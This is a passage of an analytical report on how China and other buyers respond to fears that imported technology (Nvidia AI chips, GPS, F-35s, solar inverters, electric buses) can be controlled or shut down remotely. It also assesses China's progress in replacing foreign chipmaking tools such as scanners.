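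A summons carries little legal weight in China. Any fine that followed would be at most 500,000 yuan for a company, a negligible sum for Nvidia. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. When the American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its chips from their supply chains, and other Chinese firms grew wary of it. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned that manufacturers might control foreign chips through hidden backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips.

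Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company then argued that any built-in switch would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature, whereas a hardwired kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

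Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny that its chips could be shut down remotely, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden function. But nobody has produced public evidence that contradicts the denial.

### What Chinese companies bought afterwards

On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20. According to its anonymous sources, the guidance was strongest for government and national security work by state or private companies. In September, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that officials had ordered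 new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

H20 sales collapsed. In August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company might sell $2–5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if politics allowed, but it sold about $50 million. Beijing's guidance probably caused most of the shortfall, because Washington was granting licences again by then, although it had not settled the terms of a 15% cut it wanted from the sales.

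Beijing later accepted a better Nvidia chip, the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20 for some AI work. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. In January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had orders to keep H200s out, and later that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. According to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August.

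Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. That is nearly fifty times its H20 sales in the same quarter of 2025. On 17 November 2026 Kress, then running the company, said it had stopped the shipments. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia was under pressure in Washington over smuggling, and new American export rules had come out the day before, so the halt is poor evidence of Chinese distrust.

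### Forecasts and results

Analysts predicted in 2025 that Chinese suppliers would gain ground quickly, and they were roughly right. The table compares forecasts by Bernstein and TrendForce with later figures from IDC, another research firm, and includes Nvidia's forecast for the H20.

| Forecast made in 2025 | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2025 | 54%, down from 66% in 2024 | About 55% |
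| TrendForce: Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI server chips in 2025 | 40% | About 41% |
| Nvidia: H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 | $2–5 billion if politics allowed | About $50 million |

The figures in the first two rows match closely partly by chance, because the firms measure the market slightly differently. IDC put the Chinese suppliers' share at about 30% in 2024, so the suppliers gained roughly 11 percentage points in a year.

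The Chinese share rose about as much as TrendForce had forecast, and that forecast took the American block of April into account. Beijing's guidance after the summons may simply have replaced the effect of that block, which Washington had lifted, rather than raising the share further.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. IDC's figure of 55% is higher partly because it covers the whole year, including the months before the April block. Nobody has full-year figures for 2026 yet, so it is too early to tell how much the H200 sales slowed the Chinese suppliers.

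### The bill's progress to December 2026

The Chip Security Act advanced in Congress after the summons. On 26 March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had approved the bill. The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements might be infeasible. In November, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

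In June, Huizenga offered a milder version of the original for the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the clause about kill switches and drops the explicit study of ways to modify smuggled chips. Exporters could satisfy it with audits or written attestations instead of location signals, and the department could waive the rules if they hurt American competitiveness. These changes address much of what the CAC complained about, but American critics had raised the same objections, and there is no sign that lawmakers meant to reassure Beijing.

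On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The group includes the Chip Security Act, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The same package contains a softened MATCH Act, which would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not ban it from doing so outright. If Congress passes both, it will be even harder to tell how much of China's response comes from fear of remote control and how much from fear of losing supplies or service.

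Nvidia has started using monitoring software to check where its customers' chips are. The company first presented the software as optional and said that it could not change how a chip operates. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that firms outside the United States that rent out AI computing would have to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) cautioned Chinese readers that the software is neither a built-in locator nor a remote shutdown system. But Nvidia took only about a year to make an optional feature compulsory for some customers, which gives buyers some grounds to worry about what it might add next.

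### The hope of keeping China "addicted"

On 15 July 2025, as the H20 returned to the market, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips must rework it to run on Huawei's. If they stay with Nvidia, Huawei loses customers it needs in order to improve, as Chinese toolmakers do when fabs buy foreign machines.

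Geopolitechs reports that Chinese skepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly called it an outdated chip whose sale could hold back Huawei. The Financial Times later reported that some of China's leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that regulators then moved to discourage purchases.

This makes the H20 case weaker evidence about the effect of kill switches than it first appears. Lutnick spoke six days before the security ministry's warning and 16 days before the summons. Officials might have discouraged purchases of the H20 for the same reason even if nobody had proposed a shutdown function.

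### Fear, bargaining or protection

The guidance of August 2025 reportedly set the strictest rules for the most sensitive users, as Chinese officials probably would have done if they feared a shutdown. Such officials would also have wanted to examine the chips and would have been equally suspicious of Nvidia's other models. Yet they published no technical findings, and within six months they were approving purchases of the H200. Some of the fear may well have been real, since a government might let an internet company take a risk that it would not accept for the army. But fear of a shutdown does not explain why the H200 was more acceptable than the H20.

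Bargaining with Washington explains the timing better. American and Chinese negotiators had met in Stockholm just before the summons, and the Financial Times reported in August that China wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Beijing also denied asking for the H20's return, which made it harder for Washington to present the chip as a concession. But Trump and Xi agreed a truce on 30 October, and the report about state-funded data centres appeared the following week, with no indication that officials had withdrawn the order. This suggests the complaint was more than a bargaining tool, since Beijing should otherwise have eased off once it had a deal.

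A government using security as a pretext would object to foreign chips that compete with its own and tolerate those it cannot yet match, and China did roughly that. The Financial Times reported that before officials told companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D, regulators had compared Chinese chips with the Nvidia models allowed in China and concluded that the Chinese ones were as good or better. China had no equivalent to the H200, and Beijing let some H200s in.

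Of the three explanations, protection of domestic chips fits the record best, mostly because of the H200. But "pretext" may be too strong, because a government can doubt that the H20 contains a switch and still have a security reason to prefer chips that no foreigner could put one in. The shutdown claim gave officials a respectable argument for a policy they already wanted, and they might have dropped the claim quickly if Chinese companies had no other chips to buy.

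### How far the case carries over to tools

Distrust could change orders for AI chips almost immediately because Huawei and other Chinese firms already sold alternatives. Suppose a domestic chip does 90% as much work as a foreign one for the same price. A buyer would switch if it thought the foreign chip had more than a 10% chance of being disabled at the outset. In the earlier scanner example, where the alternative was no scanner, the threshold was two in three.

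Even for AI chips, Chinese substitutes had limits. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. Advanced scanners have no good domestic substitute, so fear of a kill switch would lead to replacements only slowly, through research funding and trials of unfinished machines. Etching, deposition and cleaning tools are more like Nvidia's H20 chip, which does have domestic substitutes.

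No Chinese regulator appears to have summoned ASML over the risk of remote shutdown, although officials concerned mainly with that risk should have worried more about its scanners than about Nvidia's chips. An H20 can run in an isolated data centre without any contact with Nvidia, whereas a scanner depends on ASML's software, parts and engineers. ASML has also never issued a public denial as firm as Nvidia's. Perhaps officials feared that a public quarrel would endanger supplies they could not replace, or were already raising the matter in private. Either way, public complaints about remote shutdown seem to depend at least as much on whether the buyer can replace the product as on how exposed the buyer is to a shutdown.

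Market shares overstate how much independence China gains by replacing Nvidia's chips. SMIC makes many of Huawei's AI chips, using ASML's DUV scanners. When a buyer moves an order from Nvidia to Huawei, Nvidia loses its hold over that buyer, but Chinese fabs have to make more chips on foreign machines. China's distrust of American chips has therefore made losing the scanners more damaging to the country.

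## How other buyers reacted to imports that can be controlled from abroad

Chinese companies could drop Nvidia's H20 quickly because Huawei already sold a substitute. Governments and companies have also worried about foreign control of satellite navigation, fighter jets, solar equipment and electric buses. In all four cases, most kept using the foreign product, at least for a while.

### Satellite navigation

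GPS is an American military system that anyone can use for free. Until May 2000, the United States openly degraded the civilian signal, which could put a position off by as much as 100 metres, so other countries knew that Washington could make the system less accurate.

Stories of stronger interference are poorly documented, including China's. According to the RNT Foundation's *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*, China fired three missiles towards Taiwan during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis and lost two, which it blamed on the United States altering or denying the GPS signal. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS, so the story supports its case. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* attributes the account to a retired senior Chinese military official, and Andrews calls the incident "alleged". No public American record appears to confirm it,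 and missiles can go astray for other reasons.

China had also started work on its own system, BeiDou, before 1996. Andrews dates the plans to the 1980s, and a 2016 Chinese government white paper dates the first project to 1994. EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment* links BeiDou to an earlier humiliation in 1993, when the US Navy pursued the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe, wrongly suspecting it of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. The incident came after the first plans but before the 1994 project.

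The missile story may still explain what China built next. Users of the first BeiDou satellites had to transmit a signal to find their position, a drawback for a missile. BeiDou-2 users only had to receive signals, as with GPS, and Chan reports that Beijing spent billions of yuan on the system over a decade. China completed BeiDou's three stages in 2002, 2012 and 2020, reaching global coverage 26 years after the first project began.

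The evidence from India is weaker. Many Indian accounts trace the country's regional system, NavIC, to an American refusal to share GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. Ajey Lele, writing for an Indian defence think tank, found no official public information about any refusal. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* says only that the United States "reportedly" denied India satellite information, and relies on a 2014 newspaper article. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) presents the refusal as fact, but says India wanted GPS to reveal where Pakistani troops were, which GPS cannot do because it only tells a receiver its own position. If Washington did refuse something, it was probably satellite images or the more accurate military signal.

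India did not approve NavIC until 2006, seven years after the war, and launched the first satellite in 2013. The system is still fragile. ThePrint reported that India's science minister told parliament only four of NavIC's 11 satellites could provide positions. A receiver needs at least four, so the system had no spare.

America's European allies also built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo. In 1999 the European Commission argued that Europe should not depend on a service under foreign military control. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal the next year, but EU ministers still approved Galileo's development in 2002. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the signal that way. Galileo nevertheless began its first services in December 2016. The EU had set aside about €7 billion for satellite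 navigation for 2014–20 alone. It also wanted work for its space industry, so a stronger American promise might not have stopped the project.

All of these governments could keep using GPS. Most modern phones use several satellite systems at once, and each new system makes their location readings more reliable.

### The F-35 fighter

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin. In March 2025 the United States stopped sending weapons to Ukraine and sharing intelligence with it for about a week. Fortune (2025) linked Washington's stance on the war in Ukraine to a growing fear that the United States could also disable its allies' jets. According to an article on Lockheed Martin's website, the idea of an F-35 kill switch seems to have started as an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

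The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied on 18 March that "there is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Nobody has published evidence that this is false. But Gizmodo argued that the jet's dependence on American software amounts to a kill switch, and Xataka On argued that no country can fully operate the jet without constant American support. The United States also controls much of the work on the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars and missiles. The main risk for an owner is therefore being denied service, as it is for the owner of a scanner.

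The United States has refused to deliver F-35s to an ally, though there is no public record of it disabling any that an ally already had. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey was already developing its own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in 2024 with American engines. In 2025 Turkey ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain.

Other buyers had only a rumour to go on, and they disagreed about what to do:

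- Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of a European fighter, according to Fortune (2025). It had no order to cancel and was in a dispute with Washington over defence spending. The University of Navarra's *Spain rules out buying the F-35* notes that this left the Spanish navy with no clear replacement for its Harrier jets.
- Portugal's defence minister expressed doubts in March 2025 about buying the jet. Portugal had no F-35s then, as OPB (2025) pointed out, and does not appear to have chosen a new fighter since. Euronews' *Portugual will manufacture components for Swedish Saab fighter jets* (2026) reports some work for Portuguese industry, but not a purchase.
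- Canada began reviewing its plan to buy 88 F-35s that same month. It was still doing so in late October 2026, after receiving its first jets, according to Teige (2026), in *Canada Weighs Gripen*. The Swedish firm Saab has offered to build its Gripen fighter with Canadian companies, as Pugliese (2026) reports in *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*. The Gripen on offer also has an American engine.
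- Swiss lawmakers called for their government to cancel a $9.1 billion order, but their complaint was a 39% American tariff. The government kept the order and later said it would buy fewer jets because the price had risen.
- Denmark had more reason to worry than most, because President Trump was threatening to take Greenland from it. The chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee publicly regretted choosing the F-35. In October 2025, Denmark decided to buy 16 more.

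Gizmodo points out that neither the Canadian prime minister nor the Portuguese minister mentioned a kill switch when explaining their doubts. They talked about the United States as an ally. A government with those doubts would hesitate even if it believed the Pentagon's denial.

A European alternative collapsed in 2026. France, Germany and Spain had been planning this joint fighter since well before the rumour. Germany had already ordered 35 F-35s and may now buy more, according to *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (Sprenger, 2026).

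### Chinese solar inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Modern ones usually connect to the internet so that manufacturers can update and repair them. China has around 80% of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity, according to the IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026).

Buyers have known about this remote access for years, because manufacturers advertise it. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported a new claim from two anonymous sources, who said that communication equipment had been found in some Chinese inverters and could bypass utilities' firewalls. Reuters could not determine how many devices had been examined. pv magazine India (2025) noted that its parent magazine could not verify the report, and the security expert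 Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo".

There is better evidence that a manufacturer can stop its inverters. In November 2024, someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and the American supplier Sol-Ark. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) found no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

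Lithuania acted before the Reuters story. In November 2024, its parliament voted to stop Chinese companies from remotely controlling solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts. According to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024), the country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size. Owners could keep their Chinese equipment and buy more, but had to add safeguards. pv Europe reports that Lithuania considered a complete ban but dropped the idea because so many plants relied on cheap Chinese equipment.

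Lithuania's cybersecurity rules for solar plants applied to new plants from May 2025 and existing ones from May 2026 (pv magazine, 2024). Grid operators can now cut off plants that do not comply (*Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures*, 2026).

The European Commission went further in April 2026 and tried to change what developers buy. Most projects receiving EU money now have to exclude high-risk inverter suppliers, with a transition for projects already under way, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reports that the Commission refused to delay the 1 November deadline for these ongoing projects.

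The IEA estimates that using non-Chinese inverters adds just under 2% to the total cost of a large solar farm. If the farm would produce the same power with either type, a buyer should pay the extra once it sees more than about a 2% chance of losing the cheaper version at the outset. That threshold is far below the two in three for a scanner with no substitute. Switching is harder to justify for small systems, where the IEA puts the extra cost at around 20% for some types of inverter.

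The IEA estimates that European factories can make 95 gigawatts of inverters a year, against demand of about 90, though not always the models that buyers want. Developers in central and eastern Europe will find the change harder. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that the restrictions could cut forecast solar and storage installations there by at least 5% through 2030, as Energy Global reported in November.

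Even so, Europe will keep adding Chinese inverters. An analyst quoted in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) expects the funding rule to affect about 20% of projects and puts European demand at around 60 gigawatts. If Chinese firms supply 80% of that and lose a fifth of their sales, they would still add about 38 gigawatts a year. The figure is probably lower, since the affected projects are larger than average. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told DW that controlling roughly 10 gigawatts would be enough to seriously disrupt the grid. His members would gain from a ban, but his estimate suggests the funding rule leaves most of the danger in place.

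The owner of one solar farm has little reason to pay to prevent a blackout, since most of the harm would fall on other people. This helps explain why governments have led the response. They also want to help their own industries, as Beijing did with the H20. The Commission wants to steer more money towards European-made green technology, and it may yet extend the restrictions. In October, *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reported a recommendation to cover every part of the solar market.

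### Chinese electric buses

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, investigated what manufacturers could do to electric buses remotely. It had experts examine two buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch firm VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely. Yutong could access its bus, including the system that controls the battery and power supply, through a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus. The cameras were not connected to the internet. ScandAsia reports that Ruter had no evidence of anyone misusing the access.

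Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that these updates do not affect the vehicle's control systems. Yutong's denial is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. Ruter's account is more convincing because Ruter examined a bus and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem in its own fleet.

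Ruter kept the buses. The Yutong bus has only one outside connection, so Ruter found it easy to isolate. Ruter began setting up a way to delay and inspect updates before they reach the bus, and it is developing firewalls and stricter rules for future purchases. It wants to have these protections in place before manufacturers connect a bus's systems more closely, which would make the next generation harder to secure.

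About 850 Yutong buses were running in Norway at the time, according to EVMagz. No Norwegian operator appears to have scrapped its Chinese buses because of the test, even though European manufacturers sell alternatives.

### What buyers did and why

The table sorts the main responses. Some buyers appear more than once because they combined them.

| Response | Examples | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
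| Keep the product | Denmark's F-35s; most Chinese inverters already in Europe; GPS receivers everywhere | None at first, but the exposure remains |
| Isolate it | Lithuania's larger solar and wind farms; Ruter's Yutong buses | Up to about 18 months in Lithuania; no replacement of the main equipment |
| Change supplier | EU-funded solar projects; Turkey's Typhoons | Months to years; just under 2% extra for a large solar farm |
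| Build one's own | BeiDou, NavIC and Galileo; Turkey's KAAN | Often more than a decade; billions of euros for Galileo |

Rivalry with the seller seems to affect how seriously a buyer takes the danger, but it does not determine how the buyer responds. China and Lithuania each treated their seller as a threat, but China built its own satellite system while Lithuania added safeguards to its solar farms. The EU also built a satellite system, Galileo, even though the seller was its main ally.

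The availability of substitutes probably matters more. Europe can reject Chinese inverters because its own factories make them at a modest extra cost. Denmark had nowhere else to buy a comparable stealth fighter, so distrust of Washington did not stop it from ordering more F-35s.

When no good substitute is for sale, the buyer has to consider the cost of building one. A satellite system is expensive, but a government can pay for it without first persuading customers to give up GPS. The European fighter shows that even rich governments can fail to build a substitute when they have to share the work.

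Cutting a product off from its seller is attractive when the product can work without the seller. A bus mostly needs electricity and a driver, so Ruter lost little by blocking Yutong's access. An F-35, like an advanced scanner, could lose much of its value if its owner cut the connection.

China's position with scanners is most like its position with GPS in the 1990s. It distrusts the seller's allies, cannot buy an equivalent elsewhere and can fund a long programme, so it keeps using the foreign product while it builds its own. But scanners will probably be harder to replace than GPS was with BeiDou, because a phone can use a new satellite signal alongside GPS and lose nothing if the signal is poor, while a fab that tries a poor scanner ruins wafers.

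The timing also gives little support to the idea that news of a kill switch starts such programmes. China planned BeiDou before the missile incident, and European governments planned their joint fighter before the F-35 rumour. Fear of American control clearly contributed to Galileo, but that control was official public policy rather than a rumour.

These well-known cases probably exaggerate how often fear of remote control leads buyers to replace a product, because people rarely write about such products when buyers don't react. In 2022, for example, Russian troops stole John Deere farm machines from a dealer in Ukraine, and someone locked them remotely. The news spread around the world, but no government appears to have started a tractor programme in response.

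## How much foreign equipment China has replaced

Chinese toolmakers now receive about a fifth of what Chinese fabs spend on new machines, roughly double their share in 2021. They have a large share of the market for etching and deposition tools but almost none of the market for scanners. Published figures vary widely, partly because tools differ so much and partly because researchers measure different things.

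### Three ways to measure replacement

The most common localisation rate is the share of annual spending on new tools by fabs in China that goes to Chinese toolmakers. For front-end tools, which build circuits on wafers, the research firm MIR estimates that this share rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, according to 凤凰网科技's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). For machines that package and test chips, it rose from 19% to 36%. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a report from the brokerage Bernstein, also gives 21% for front-end tools, up from 16% in 2024.

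Many headlines use a higher figure, 35%, from the Chinese research firm JW Insights. The firm estimates that in 2025 Chinese tools made up 35% of installed machines, up from 25% a year earlier, and about 23% of spending on new equipment. Its definitions appear in a Korean newspaper article, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). In South Korea, domestic tools make up about 20% of installed machines.

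The 35% has been described as a share of the machines already in Chinese fabs, but that is hard to believe. Suppose the fabs had 100 machines at the end of 2024, 25 of them Chinese. To reach 35% a year later, they would have had to add more than 15 machines if all the new ones were Chinese, or 67 if half were. More likely, Chinese tools made up 35% of the machines that fabs installed during 2025. The summary in Wang (2026), *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, fits either meaning.

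If the 35% refers to one year's machines, the average Chinese tool cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one, since 35% of the machines accounted for only 23% of the spending. The Chinese share of all machines in use would be well below 35%, because older machines are mostly foreign.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead measures Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales, using revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights. The data do not show where each tool went, so they cannot measure localisation directly, and they leave out tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use. ETO, the CSET project that publishes the figures, assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Mattson, a US-based maker of machines that strip off used resist, counts as Chinese because Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016.

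Chinese toolmakers' shares of world sales look small partly because most of the world's fabs are outside China. China accounts for about 37% of global spending on chip equipment. In deposition, Chinese firms had 9.8% of world sales in 2025. If they had sold all of those tools at home, and China's share of deposition spending were also 37%, they would have had about 26% of the Chinese market. This is close to Lin and colleagues' estimate of 27%, which makes both figures more believable.

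| Measure | What it counts | Chinese share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Money spent on new tools in China | 21–23% |
| Installed machines | Number of machines, probably those installed that year | 35% |
| World sales | Toolmakers' revenue in all countries | From 0.2% for lithography to 12.6% for polishing |

### Progress by type of tool

*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) gives the latest world shares. The table lists them beside estimates of what Chinese fabs buy.

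| Type of tool | Chinese share of purchases in China, 2025 | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | No comparable estimate | 12.6% |
| Etching | 31% (Lin and colleagues, dry etching only) or 37% (MIR) | 10.2%, including cleaning |
| Cleaning | 30% (MIR) | Included with etching |
| Deposition | 27% (Lin and colleagues) | 9.8% |
| Ion implantation | 13% (Lin and colleagues) | Up 2.8 percentage points on 2024 |
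| Measurement and inspection | 10% (Lin and colleagues) | No comparable estimate |
| Lithography | Low single digits (Lin and colleagues) | 0.2% |

Chinese firms have gained share fastest in etching. MIR put their share of etching equipment purchases at 10% in 2021, and it nearly quadrupled in four years. They do best on older production lines, where Chinese etchers hold roughly 50–60% of the market and Chinese resist strippers more than 80%, according to JW Insights data in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*.

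Polishing tools flatten the wafer between steps. CSET considers them less complex than other fabrication tools. Chinese companies' share of world sales rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, and one company, Hwatsing, drove nearly all of that gain. The rise shows how quickly fabs can change suppliers once a usable machine exists.

China's average progress in replacing foreign equipment can hide gaps in particular types of machine. In 2024 Chinese firms had 7% of world deposition sales but less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, which deposits films one atomic layer at a time and matters most for advanced chips. Lin and colleagues also find very low localisation for the track, the machine that coats wafers with resist and develops them after exposure, so a fab with a Chinese scanner would probably still need a foreign track.

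China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that Naura rose from eighth among the world's chip-equipment makers by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025. Only ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sold more.

### Scanners on sale, under test and planned

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs in lithography often mix machines that fabs can buy with prototypes and production plans.

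Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has sold scanners for years, but only for older chips. In 2024 it had 4% of the world market for i-line scanners, which use a longer wavelength of light than DUV machines. It also makes a 90-nanometre-class DUV scanner. As of May 2026, Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company was mass-producing its 28-nanometre-class machine.

Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, began testing a prototype immersion DUV scanner in 2025. Immersion scanners put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. SMIC has been testing the machine and reportedly hopes to use it in 28-nanometre production in 2027. The machine resembles a model ASML introduced in 2008.

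In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners and planned to build about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in a story that The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and no website, and it has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It shares an address with Yuliangsheng, so its scanner may well be a version of the one at SMIC.

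Reports differ on whether the first machines have been delivered. On 29 July, Reuters wrote that deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were still to come in 2026, and its source expected more testing. A day later, DIGITIMES reported in *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) that Aishengna had delivered all five and that fabs were testing them. In late August, TrendForce wrote in *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) that the first deliveries were still expected later in the year. None of these reports describes an Aishengna scanner making chips for sale.

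| Machine | Furthest stage reported | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's i-line and 90-nanometre scanners | On sale | Already in use for older chips |
| SMEE's 28-nanometre scanner | In development | Unclear, since Aishengna has taken in a team from SMEE |
| Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner | Under test at SMIC | 28-nanometre production in 2027 |
| Aishengna's immersion scanner | In production; five delivered for testing, or about to be | About 20 more in 2027 |
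| EUV prototype | Built in a laboratory | Years of work before production |

Aishengna plans to make far fewer scanners than China imports. TrendForce cites a count of 95 DUV scanners imported in 2025. If imports stayed at that level and Aishengna met its target, its 20 machines would make up about a sixth of the scanners Chinese fabs received in 2027. They would probably do less than a sixth of the work. JPMorgan analysts quoted in the Reuters story said volume production depends on yield, speed, reliability over thousands of wafers, and overlay, which is how accurately each layer lines up with the one below.

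Forecasts for these machines vary widely. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion scanners to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as embarrassing for that forecast. Five machines a year is not commercial scale, but 20 reliable ones in 2027 would suggest that the mid-2030s is too late. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 for a viable domestic scanner that can make seven-nanometre chips. Two months earlier, the same site had said that production below ten nanometres using only domestic tools was unlikely before 2030.

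A working Chinese scanner would not end China's dependence on imports. James notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV scanner. The prototype is in a laboratory in Shenzhen and had not produced any chips as of August 2026 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). After building its own prototype, ASML needed nearly two decades to solve the problems that kept yields low. China may need less time because it knows the approach works, but no public evidence shows its prototype printing wafers at a useful speed.

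### What copying can and cannot teach

Former ASML engineers reportedly helped build the EUV prototype by studying older machines and their parts. Gilli and colleagues accept that access to an ASML machine can reveal some design choices and speed up learning about components and subsystems, but they doubt it can replace experience integrating them.

China's experience with DUV scanners gives some support to this argument. Chinese fabs have run hundreds of ASML's DUV machines, many for years, yet the best-documented domestic immersion scanner is comparable to a design that was 18 years old in 2026. Having machines to take apart has evidently not been enough to catch up. Hiring is harder to dismiss, because an engineer who has spent years on integration can bring some of that experience to a new employer.

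Senior Chinese executives are also pessimistic. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and leaders of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*. They complained that public money was spread over too many competing projects and urged a single national effort. Wang described ASML as merely the integrator of other companies' work. On that view, a single well-funded company would not be enough, because China has to replace a network of thousands of suppliers.

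The state of Chinese lithography supports what the executives said about the industry's weakness, though they had a reason to stress it because their own companies could benefit from a national programme. Aishengna looks like an attempt at the consolidation they wanted, but it was founded in August 2023, long before their appeal.

### YMTC's target and falling margins

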